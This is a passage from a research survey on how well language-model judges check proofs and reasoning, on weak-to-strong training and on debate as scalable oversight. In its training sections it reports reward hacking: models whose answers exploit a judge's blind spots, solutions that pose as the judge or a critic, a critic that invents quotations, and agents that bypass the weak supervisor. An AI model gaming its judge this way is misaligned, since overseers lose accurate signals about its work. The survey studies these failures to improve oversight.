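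Pandit and colleagues compare one model's ability to check proofs with its ability to write them, whereas Zhou and colleagues hold the judge fixed and change the generator. The finding by Pandit and colleagues is therefore compatible with the evidence that judges catch fewer errors as generators get stronger. A model may check its own proofs better than it writes them and still catch fewer mistakes in a stronger model's proofs.

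Hard2Verify tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 as judges of their own and each other's solutions. All three caught errors more easily in Claude's solutions than in those of the two stronger models. But the difficulty of catching a model's errors doesn't follow its strength exactly. GPT-5 wrote more fully correct solutions than Gemini, yet both models caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini also accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's.

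### Noticing an error and locating it

A judge can detect that a solution contains an error without being able to locate it. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, measured the difference between these two abilities by planting errors at known positions. They started with 450 mathematical solutions, with a median of 13 steps, in which human annotators had approved every step. In each solution, an LLM rewrote one step from the middle so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it.

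The judges had two tasks. In the single-step task, they received the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. In the full-solution task, they received the whole solution and had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. Mittal and Arike also ran both tasks on the original solutions to measure false alarms.

| Judge | Single step: error caught | Single step: false alarm | Full solution: some error reported | Full solution: exact step named | Full solution: false alarm |
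|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

On full solutions, the judges reported an error in about nine of ten altered solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the sound solutions. The annotators may have missed real flaws in a few of these, but probably not in half of them. Balanced accuracy was 91% on single steps and 77% on full solutions for o4-mini, and 86% and 67% for GPT-4.1.

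When the judges reported an error in an altered solution, they pointed to a step within two steps of the planted error 76% to 81% of the time. On average they pointed 0.4 to 1.2 steps too early, which Mittal and Arike attribute to judges stopping at the first step that looks suspicious. o4-mini caught planted errors more often in steps full of mathematical symbols than in steps written mostly in words.

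Judges may place natural errors too late in a solution. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) argues that a plausible wrong step may not look suspicious until its consequences appear in later steps. In Mittal and Arike's test, the later steps were written for the original solution and don't carry the planted error forward, so a judge reading the full solution could notice that they conflict with the altered step. A generator's own mistake usually creates no such conflict, because the generator continues from it, so real errors may be harder to find than the planted ones.

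### Missing steps

Judges are particularly bad at detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps from the same 450 solutions and had judges rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% removed, the judges' average scores were between 2.9 and 3.3. Reference scores from GPT-4.1, which was given the original solutions and the deleted steps, averaged 2.2 on these solutions. Those references aren't human judgements, and some of the deleted steps may have been unnecessary. But the judges' scores also correlated weakly with the references, at 0.33 or less, so they were a poor guide to which solutions were missing the most.

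*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in people and models. The study used written explanations of moral judgements about situations shown in pictures, and altered some by leaving out a step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. Participants reported errors in 39% of explanations with a missing step, 69% of those with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 16% of the sound ones.

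Six models that can read images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same task. Depending on the model, they caught 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the invented details, but only 30% to 68% of the missing steps. Asking again rarely helped. When Park and colleagues asked five times on a smaller set, 58% of the missing steps went unnoticed every time, while the contradictions were caught every time.

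The judge did best when its prompt described the types of error. With a generic prompt, it caught 31% of the missing steps and raised false alarms on 20% of sound explanations. With the types of error described, it caught 79% at the same false alarm rate. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Balanced accuracy was about 56% with the generic prompt, 80% with the error types and 70% with the missing-steps prompt.

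Moral explanations are an imprecise test, because readers can reasonably disagree about which steps are needed. Similar failures occur in mathematics. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an identity held in general after proving it at a single point. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the gap. It also approved a proof by cases from Claude Sonnet 4 that omitted one case. Every line in such a proof may be true, so a judge has to work out what a complete proof requires to detect the omission.

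### Length and backtracking

The solutions in Hard2Verify are exam-style write-ups of about nine steps. The reasoning a model writes while working on a problem is usually longer and less orderly. It often includes backtracking, which *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as revising or abandoning an earlier step, approach or calculation in favour of a new one.

A judge has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer solution. In Mittal and Arike's single-step task, o4-mini wrongly flagged 10.4% of sound steps. If those false alarms were independent, only 24% of sound 13-step solutions would pass a check of every step. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster in the same solutions, so more sound solutions pass. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 6% of the sound steps in Hard2Verify, so about 59% of sound nine-step solutions would pass if its errors were independent.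 Based on GPT-5's response-level scores, at least 86% of the fully correct solutions passed.

Length may also bias a judge's choice between two answers. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs that set a correct answer with no explanation against a long, wrong explanation. It reports a clear length bias in small general models and specialised judges, and some of the same weaknesses in stronger commercial models.

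Backtracking makes it harder to tell whether a wrong step matters. Suppose a model makes a mistake in step 12, notices it in step 20 and starts again from step 11. Steps 12 to 19 are wrong, but the final answer doesn't depend on them. A judge that rejects any solution with a wrong step would reject this one even if the final answer is correct. To avoid that, the judge has to work out which steps the model abandoned and ignore them.

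*ReasoningFlow* (2026), which maps how the steps in long reasoning traces depend on one another, found that most erroneous steps don't contribute to the final answer. Some belong to abandoned attempts, and others are never used in later steps. For OpenAI's open gpt-oss model and the models that don't write long reasoning, the share of unused errors was low on AIME competition problems and much higher on GPQA's multiple-choice science questions, where a model can make a mistake and still choose the right option. The study concludes that checking steps alone is likely to be a poor way to predict whether the final answer is correct.

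People also struggle with long reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), participants looking for errors called it repetitive and badly organised, and several couldn't trace premises to conclusions when the model had corrected itself, branched or edited earlier claims.

A model's written reasoning may also not show how it reached its answer. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on reasoning copied from unrelated problems still answered 82% of problems of a familiar size correctly, but none of the reasoning they wrote passed a step-by-step check.

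### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can check a proof in place of the judge if someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a programming language made for this. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and each step of the proof as code, and the program checks that the conclusion follows from the premises under fixed rules. Better prose from a more capable generator doesn't affect this check, so the program's detection rate shouldn't fall as generators improve.

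How often a judge accepts wrong proofs matters most when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a model attempts open research problems and 5% of its proofs are correct. A judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones would have a precision of 19%, so about four out of five accepted proofs would be wrong. If it accepted only 1% of wrong proofs, precision would be 83%. A formal check should accept almost no wrong proofs, provided the formal statement matches what the author meant.

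The weak point of formal checking is the formal statement, because a badly chosen definition can make it differ from the intended theorem even when the proof is valid. A person therefore still has to read the definitions and the theorem, which are usually much shorter than the proof. Formal checking also doesn't show whether a result is new or interesting.

*VeryTrace* (2026) extends the idea to ordinary chains of thought. A generator model writes the reasoning, and another model translates it into code that a checking system can test for invalid inferences, broken constraints and wrong calculations. The generator can then receive a report that, for example, a calculation in step 12 gives 42 where the reasoning has 35. But if the translating model misreads a step, the system checks something the generator didn't write.

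Formal checking covers only part of the mathematical research that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the company published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and warned of possible issues in results without a formal version.

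Readers found errors in the proofs within a day. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7 after a sign error was found in a proof, and revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. About 42% of the main results had a formal version at that point. A sign error is easy to overlook in a long argument, but a formal check normally exposes it.

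For the other 58%, someone still has to read the proofs. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the work, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that the consultation wasn't an endorsement of the proofs. The group asks laboratories to supply formal proofs whenever possible and says people still need to understand machine-written arguments and check them collectively.

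## Training a stronger model on a weaker judge's verdicts

A developer that has no judge stronger than its best model may have to train that model on a weaker judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. The hope behind weak-to-strong generalization is that the model will learn the task from those verdicts without copying all the mistakes.

### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI designed the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the person. The experiment uses fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on examples of one task, and has three steps.

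1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labels new examples and gets some of them wrong.
2. Fine-tune a large model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision.

The result is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, writes as

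share of the gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels scores 1. For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time and training on correct labels would bring the student to 90%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.5.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, trained with amounts of computation that differed by up to a factor of about ten million. The students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins. On 22 sets of text classification questions, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when the two models were close in size and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.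 On the task closest to judging, predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to how much a large model learns about language and facts before it sees any labels. The supervisor then only has to show it which task to do. But the students also learned some of the supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before the student had seen every example once. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the recovered share by about 5 points on preferences and 15 on text classification, but finding the peak requires the correct labels.

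Larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, although the training pushed all of them to imitate the supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three conditions under which earlier theory predicts that a student will outperform its supervisor: the student can represent more than the supervisor, its training penalises complicated solutions more heavily, or its training stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors.

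Burns and colleagues also reduced the copying directly by adding a term to the training objective that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share recovered on text classification from about 25% to nearly 80%. The term slightly lowered the performance of smaller students, and no method they tested worked on all three tasks.

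The researchers give two reasons why the real problem may be harder. Their student models were pretrained on text by capable people, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Future models may also be very good at predicting what a human supervisor would say, which would make it easier for them to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

### What the supervisor passes on

Goel and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models to find out where the student's gains come from. They paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion), and trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the text classification tasks, using the confidence term. The table gives average accuracy over the 180 runs.

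| Model | Accuracy | Difference from the untrained student |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% | – |
| Supervisor | 79.2% | +4.1 points |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% | +7.4 |
| Student trained on correct labels (the usual ceiling) | 86.3% | +11.2 |
| Usual ceiling plus everything else the supervisor gets right | 89.2% | +14.1 |

On these averages, the student closed 3.3 points of the 7.1-point gap between the supervisor and the usual ceiling, or about 46%. The gap to the higher ceiling was 10 points, so the student closed 33% of it.

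"Weak" here means smaller. The supervisor had already been fine-tuned on correct labels, so it started 4.1 points ahead of its student. Some of the student's improvement is therefore expected, since it learned from a better-informed teacher. A judge that checks a frontier model, by contrast, usually solves fewer of the problems than that model does.

The student gained less on tasks where its answers were more similar to its supervisor's before training, as measured by CAPA, which adjusts for chance agreement. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85. Much of this reflects accuracy, since a supervisor that is much more accurate than its student is less similar to it and has more to teach. After controlling for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35. This is still statistically significant, but similarity explains about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. On this evidence,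 similarity between the two models is a drawback in training as well as in judging, though a modest one in training.

To separate the student's own knowledge from what it learned from the supervisor, Goel and colleagues divided the test questions into four parts, according to whether the supervisor was right and whether the student trained on correct labels was right. Two of the parts are informative:

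- Where the supervisor was wrong and the student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. It can't have learned these answers from the supervisor, so the training must have drawn out what it already knew.
- Where the supervisor was right and the student trained on correct labels was wrong, the student trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these answers to knowledge the supervisor passed on.

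The accuracies in the table imply that the first part holds about 10% of the questions and the second about 3%. The student's own knowledge would then account for roughly 7 points of its accuracy and the supervisor's knowledge for about 1. The supervisor's share may be too high, because two copies of a model trained on different labels will disagree on some borderline questions whoever wrote the labels, and these tasks have only two possible answers. Training a second copy on a different set of correct labels would show how much of the 42.2% is chance.

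### Later work on weak verdicts

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment on tasks much closer to judging, which were choosing between two chat responses, checking mathematical answers and checking code. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B on the labels of the much smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat task and recovered at most 23% of the gap.

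Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) then gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6, which recovered 97% in five days. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on code. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made results on code worse.

These figures overstate what a weak supervisor can do alone. The agents could submit unlimited attempts to a server that scored them against the correct labels, so they chose their methods using information that a real overseer of a stronger model wouldn't have. Some also bypassed the supervisor, for example by always choosing the most common answer to a mathematics problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

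One of the agents' better methods also failed at a larger scale. For each example, it combines the weak label with the strong model's own preference, giving more weight to whichever seems more reliable. When Wen and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by only half a point, which is within the noise. Sonnet 4's preferences between responses, measured from a single-word choice, were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking for these preferences would have helped. Still, the failure fits the earlier evidence that most of the gain comes from the student's knowledge, since a method that can't draw on that knowledge has only the weak labels to use.

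*Trust Functions* (2026) tries to remove wrong labels instead of correcting them. It trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity which of the supervisor's labels are right, then trains the student only on the labels that look reliable. On general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained this way matched students trained on correct labels and sometimes beat them. Each student can then supervise a larger one. The method depends on the supervisor's internal activity being different when its labels are right than when they are wrong, which is least likely for mistakes it makes with full confidence.

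### When the verdict becomes a reward

In all these experiments, the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers itself and the judge's scores act as rewards. Burns and colleagues left this out. The difference matters because the judge's acceptance rate, p·t + (1 − p)·f, can rise either because the student is right more often (higher p) or because it writes more of the wrong answers that the judge accepts (higher f).

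An invented example shows how the second way can win. Suppose 40% of a student's answers are correct, 50% contain ordinary mistakes and 10% contain one particular fallacy. The judge accepts 90% of the correct answers, 10% of the ordinary mistakes and every answer with the fallacy. Each round of training scales the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to how often the judge accepts it. For comparison, a second judge also accepts 90% of correct answers but has a 25% chance of accepting any wrong answer. At the start, the two judges have the same *t* and *f*.

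| Rounds of training | Answers accepted by the judge with the blind spot | Correct answers, judge with the blind spot | Correct answers, judge with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 84% | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 91% | 76% | 90% |
| 5 | 93% | 70% | over 99% |
| 10 | 94% | 58% | over 99% |
| 20 | 97% | 33% | over 99% |

When the judge's errors are random, the student learns almost perfectly, because correct answers always score higher on average than wrong ones. When the judge has the blind spot, accuracy peaks after two rounds and then falls while the judge's approval keeps rising. The judge's scores alone would show steady progress. Similarly, in Rajput and colleagues' training loop, the error rate measured by the judge stayed near 3% throughout.

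The outcome depends on how often the judge accepts the fallacy compared with correct answers. If it accepted the fallacy only 80% of the time, the fallacy would still disappear, but slowly. If it accepted every correct answer and every fallacy, accuracy would level off at 80%. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found the same three outcomes in controlled training runs whose checker consistently gave the wrong reward to answers with a certain property. It concludes that the outcome depends on the type of error, so the overall error rate is not enough to predict it.

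A judge's blind spot does the most damage when the student already makes the errors the judge misses. In the example, the fallacy becomes more common than correct answers after 14 rounds because it starts in a tenth of the student's answers. If it started in one in a thousand, this would take nearly 60 rounds, and ordinary training might never get that far. A judge and a student built from the same model, like DeepSeek's, are likely to share such fallacies from the start.

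### Choosing the best of many answers

A judge's mistakes matter even without training if a system samples many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive how much this improves the answer. Let *P* be the judge's score for an answer and *G* its true quality, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ρ be their correlation. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, then

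G = ρ·P + √(1 − ρ²)·Z,

where *Z* is random variation unrelated to the score. The system picks an answer by looking only at *P*, so *Z* averages to zero for the chosen answer, and

expected quality of the chosen answer = ρ × expected maximum of N scores.

The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the answer with the highest score would raise quality by that much with a perfect judge, and by half as much, or 0.88, with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality. By the same formula, the weaker judge would need about 31 samples to match a perfect judge's best of 4.

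In this model, more samples never make the result worse, because it assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to anything the selection can exploit and that the correlation holds for extreme scores as well as typical ones. Reddy M and Karmakar tested those assumptions on short computer programs, using a simple statistical scorer that looked only at which instructions a program contained. They ran each program to measure its true quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The quality of the program the scorer chose peaked at around 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.83. In a larger set of programs, quality levelled off instead of falling, but a scorer with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of what a perfect judge did.

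The formula was wrong in the other direction for LLM judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 to 48 solutions to each programming problem, and Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Sonnet 4.6 scored them without running the code. Haiku's scores correlated only weakly (about 0.12) with the test results, yet the solutions it chose from 32 were 74% as good as the best available. Its scores ranked the top solutions better than the correlation suggests. The 74% overstates how much Haiku's judging helped, because it measures total quality, and a randomly chosen solution would already pass some tests.

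As the number of candidates rose from 2 to 32, the quality of Haiku's choices on one benchmark fell from 84% to 73% of the best available. Sonnet's fell from 86% to 82%, which was not a significant change. The problems are easy for current models, and the researchers left out about half of them because all the solutions to each were equally good.

A judge can overrate answers that weren't written to deceive it. Among 32 ordinary solutions to each problem, the one Haiku overrated most scored on average 0.53 higher with Haiku than with the tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning repeatedly favors such overrated answers, because it samples answers, trains the model toward those that score well, and samples again from the changed model.

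### Errors within a training group

Developers often train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's reward is how many standard deviations its score is above the group's average, much as in Xu and colleagues' training of a judge. One argument for GRPO is that averaging over a group smooths out individual scoring errors, but this requires the errors to be independent.

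*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examines 24,998 groups of eight answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B to mathematics problems. Simple programs scored the answers by comparing them with the key, and the programs' errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By the formula used for panels of judges, eight answers are then equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). In a smaller sample from the 7-billion-parameter version, the correlation was 0.66.

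Much of this correlation comes from the form of the answers. It was 0.69 for answers with square roots and almost zero for answers complicated only by a unit written as text. A program that can't read square roots will probably reject every correct answer to a problem whose answer contains one. Some of the correlation may also reflect difficulty, since the programs err more often on some problems than on others, and Xin doesn't separate the two effects. The correlations also cover only rule-based programs, and LLM judges fail for other reasons. But an LLM judge that misses a particular fallacy will presumably miss it whenever an answer to the problem contains it.

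An error that affects all eight answers equally does little harm, because identical scores give every answer a reward of zero and the model learns nothing. An error that affects only some answers is worse. Suppose all eight are wrong and two contain a fallacy the judge accepts. Those two each get a reward of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, as if the two had been correct. Over many problems, random errors mostly cancel out, but the rewards for a fallacy that the judge always accepts add up.

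### Training runs with imperfect rewards

Reddy M and Karmakar also used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to write short programs for 400 steps, with four versions of the reward. In three versions, the reward came from a simple scorer that had learned to predict test results from surface features of the code. They left the scorer unchanged in one of these versions. In the other two, they refitted it every 25 steps on a tenth of the new programs, using labels from an LLM judge in one and from real tests in the other. The fourth version used real tests as the reward.

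| Source of the reward | Final reward during training | Final score on real tests | Best score on real tests during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged scorer | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Scorer refitted on an LLM judge's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Scorer refitted on real tests | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real tests | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.687 |

The version with the highest reward wrote the worst programs. With the unchanged scorer, the model ended up writing fragments of about 17 tokens that scored well but almost never worked. Refitting on the LLM judge's labels prevented part of the collapse, but real tests worked better. The judge's labels differed from the test results by 0.32 on average. Some of the decline has another cause, because even the model trained on real tests finished well below its best score. This was a single run with a deliberately crude scorer, so it shows what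 can happen when the reward is fixed, but not how fast a reasoning judge would fail.

Random errors do less harm, although the effect depends on the model's background. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models on problems where a chosen fraction of the reward labels was wrong. The Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science, but Qwen on graph puzzles and Llama on mathematics got worse once half or more of the labels were wrong. Llama earned nearly the same training reward however many labels were wrong, which suggests that it was memorising them.

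The models that learned from noisy rewards were those whose written steps already supported their final answers before reinforcement learning began. Rahman and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model this trait by first training it on worked reasoning, and it then learned from noisy rewards too. Training it on the final solutions alone didn't help.

Several 2026 methods let a weaker model guide a stronger one in reinforcement learning without making the weaker model the judge. In *It Takes 8 Tokens* (2026), a weaker model inserts a few words partway through the stronger model's reasoning to steer it away from a dead end. The stronger model then finishes the solution, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is verifiably correct. *Allspark* (2026) describes a method, OPRD, that adjusts the stronger model's updates according to how the weaker model changed during its own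 training, with a separate checker supplying the reward. Another method, Direct-OPD, uses that change in the weaker model as the reward itself. The first two methods need answers that can be checked without the weaker model, so they offer little help when its verdict is the only one available.

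## Debate and other ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger model

A developer without a strong judge can try to help a weak one by changing what it reads. For example, a clear objection to a wrong answer should make the judge less likely to accept that answer, and the stronger model may be able to write the objection when the judge can't. Researchers call the wider problem of supervising systems more capable than the supervisor "scalable oversight".

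### What the judge sees

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of the stronger model argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge (a person or a model) reads the exchange and picks a side. In the earlier problem about Paul, Jesse and the first six primes, if one debater defends GPT-4o's answer of 25/36, the other can reply that both people might choose 2 and that 2 + 2 is even. The judge then has to check only that short claim instead of searching the whole solution. The hope is that once debaters have trained against each other, telling the truth convincingly will be the best strategy for both.

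In consultancy, a single copy of the model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Researchers usually assign the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believes the consultant has 50% accuracy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary use has the same structure, since a person often must decide whether to accept one model's answer. Debate and consultancy also have open versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters argues for the answer it believes.

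A third method adds a critique, in which a helper model lists the flaws it finds in an answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, describe earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported flaws that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise.

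Prover-verifier games change how solutions are written. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a generator (the prover) to write solutions that a small judge (the verifier) could evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this rewards legible reasoning rather than true conclusions, and fluent reasoning can mislead a judge.

### Weaker judges and stronger debaters in 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. Every question had two possible answers. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debaters and consultants, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models.

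Debate beat consultancy on all types of task, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant often has to argue for a wrong answer. The table compares debate with a judge that answers the question on its own. In the reading tasks, the debaters could see an article that the judge couldn't.

| Judge | Reading tasks with a hidden article | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
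| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Debate helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and every judge did even better when it could read the article. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were the judges that best represented a weaker supervisor when nothing was hidden, and debate helped them little or not at all.

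The open versions, in which the model chooses which answer to argue for, are closer to practice. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose the correct answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. In open consultancy, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of its wrong choices, but also a few more of its correct ones.

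Additional rounds of debate made no significant difference. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict either lowered accuracy or had no significant effect, perhaps because weak judges trusted their own reasoning over the debaters' better arguments. These judges were not trained to reason, so the result doesn't contradict the gains that later reasoning judges showed.

### When a critic helps

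Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate in 2026. A proposer writes an answer, and a critic (the same model in another role) agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker judge, which sees the whole problem, then decides whether the answer is correct. The tasks were competitive programming and ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles about patterns in grids.

The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores on its "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. Each score combines how often that verdict is right with how often the judge gives it when it should. The baseline was open consultancy, where the proposer defends its own answer without a critic.

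| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Proposer solves | Judge solves | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
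| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but was still significant. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 points while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same, which is the improvement a developer wants from a training signal.

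The successful pairings differed from the others in two ways. The critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was without a critic, and the judge checked the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge checked the work in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when it had no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when it had one, and then it mostly summarised what the critic had written. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so it is unclear from these results which one matters more.

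One critique was enough in the successful pairings, where adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant didn't close the gap, so the gain there came from the independent check rather than the extra computation.

Weak judges may need a less adversarial format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step until they agree. When the models were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with this method than with debate, while the two stronger groups of judges did 3.7 and 2.8 points worse. These figures come from a single pair of models, but they fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that some weaker judges don't verify a critic's claims.

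### People and models as judges

Debate may help human judges more reliably than it helps model judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges were 507 non-experts, who chose between two statements before and after the debate. The study was designed so that about half of them would start with a false belief about the general topic.

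Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Guessing would be right half the time, so most of the gain from debate came from correcting false beliefs. Weighted voting among several people reached 65.3% accuracy.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers didn't give them a prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of significance (p = 0.068). No way of combining several model judges significantly improved accuracy.

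Debaters can exploit weaknesses in human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases (62%). They tended to judge more accurately when they relied on physical evidence, but the samples were small.

### Debate during training

Debate is mainly meant to provide a training signal, but the models in the experiments above hadn't been trained to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on questions about a text hidden from the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker judge's verdicts to train a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about two thirds of the problems and was not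 updated during training.

In the debate version, the model writes a solution and then, in a separate role, a critique arguing against it. The judge reads both and gives eight verdicts. The solver's reward is the share *r* of verdicts that favour the solution, and the critic's is 1 − *r*. The researchers compared this with training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training on the answer key.

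| Training signal | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. About 30% of the way through training, some 90% of the solutions contained text that posed as the judge or a critic. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points of accuracy because finding the peak requires an answer key.

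The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every exchange, so the researchers capped critiques at 50 to 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level of the normal judge with a single critique. Rebuttals helped in training, although they added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests of fixed models.

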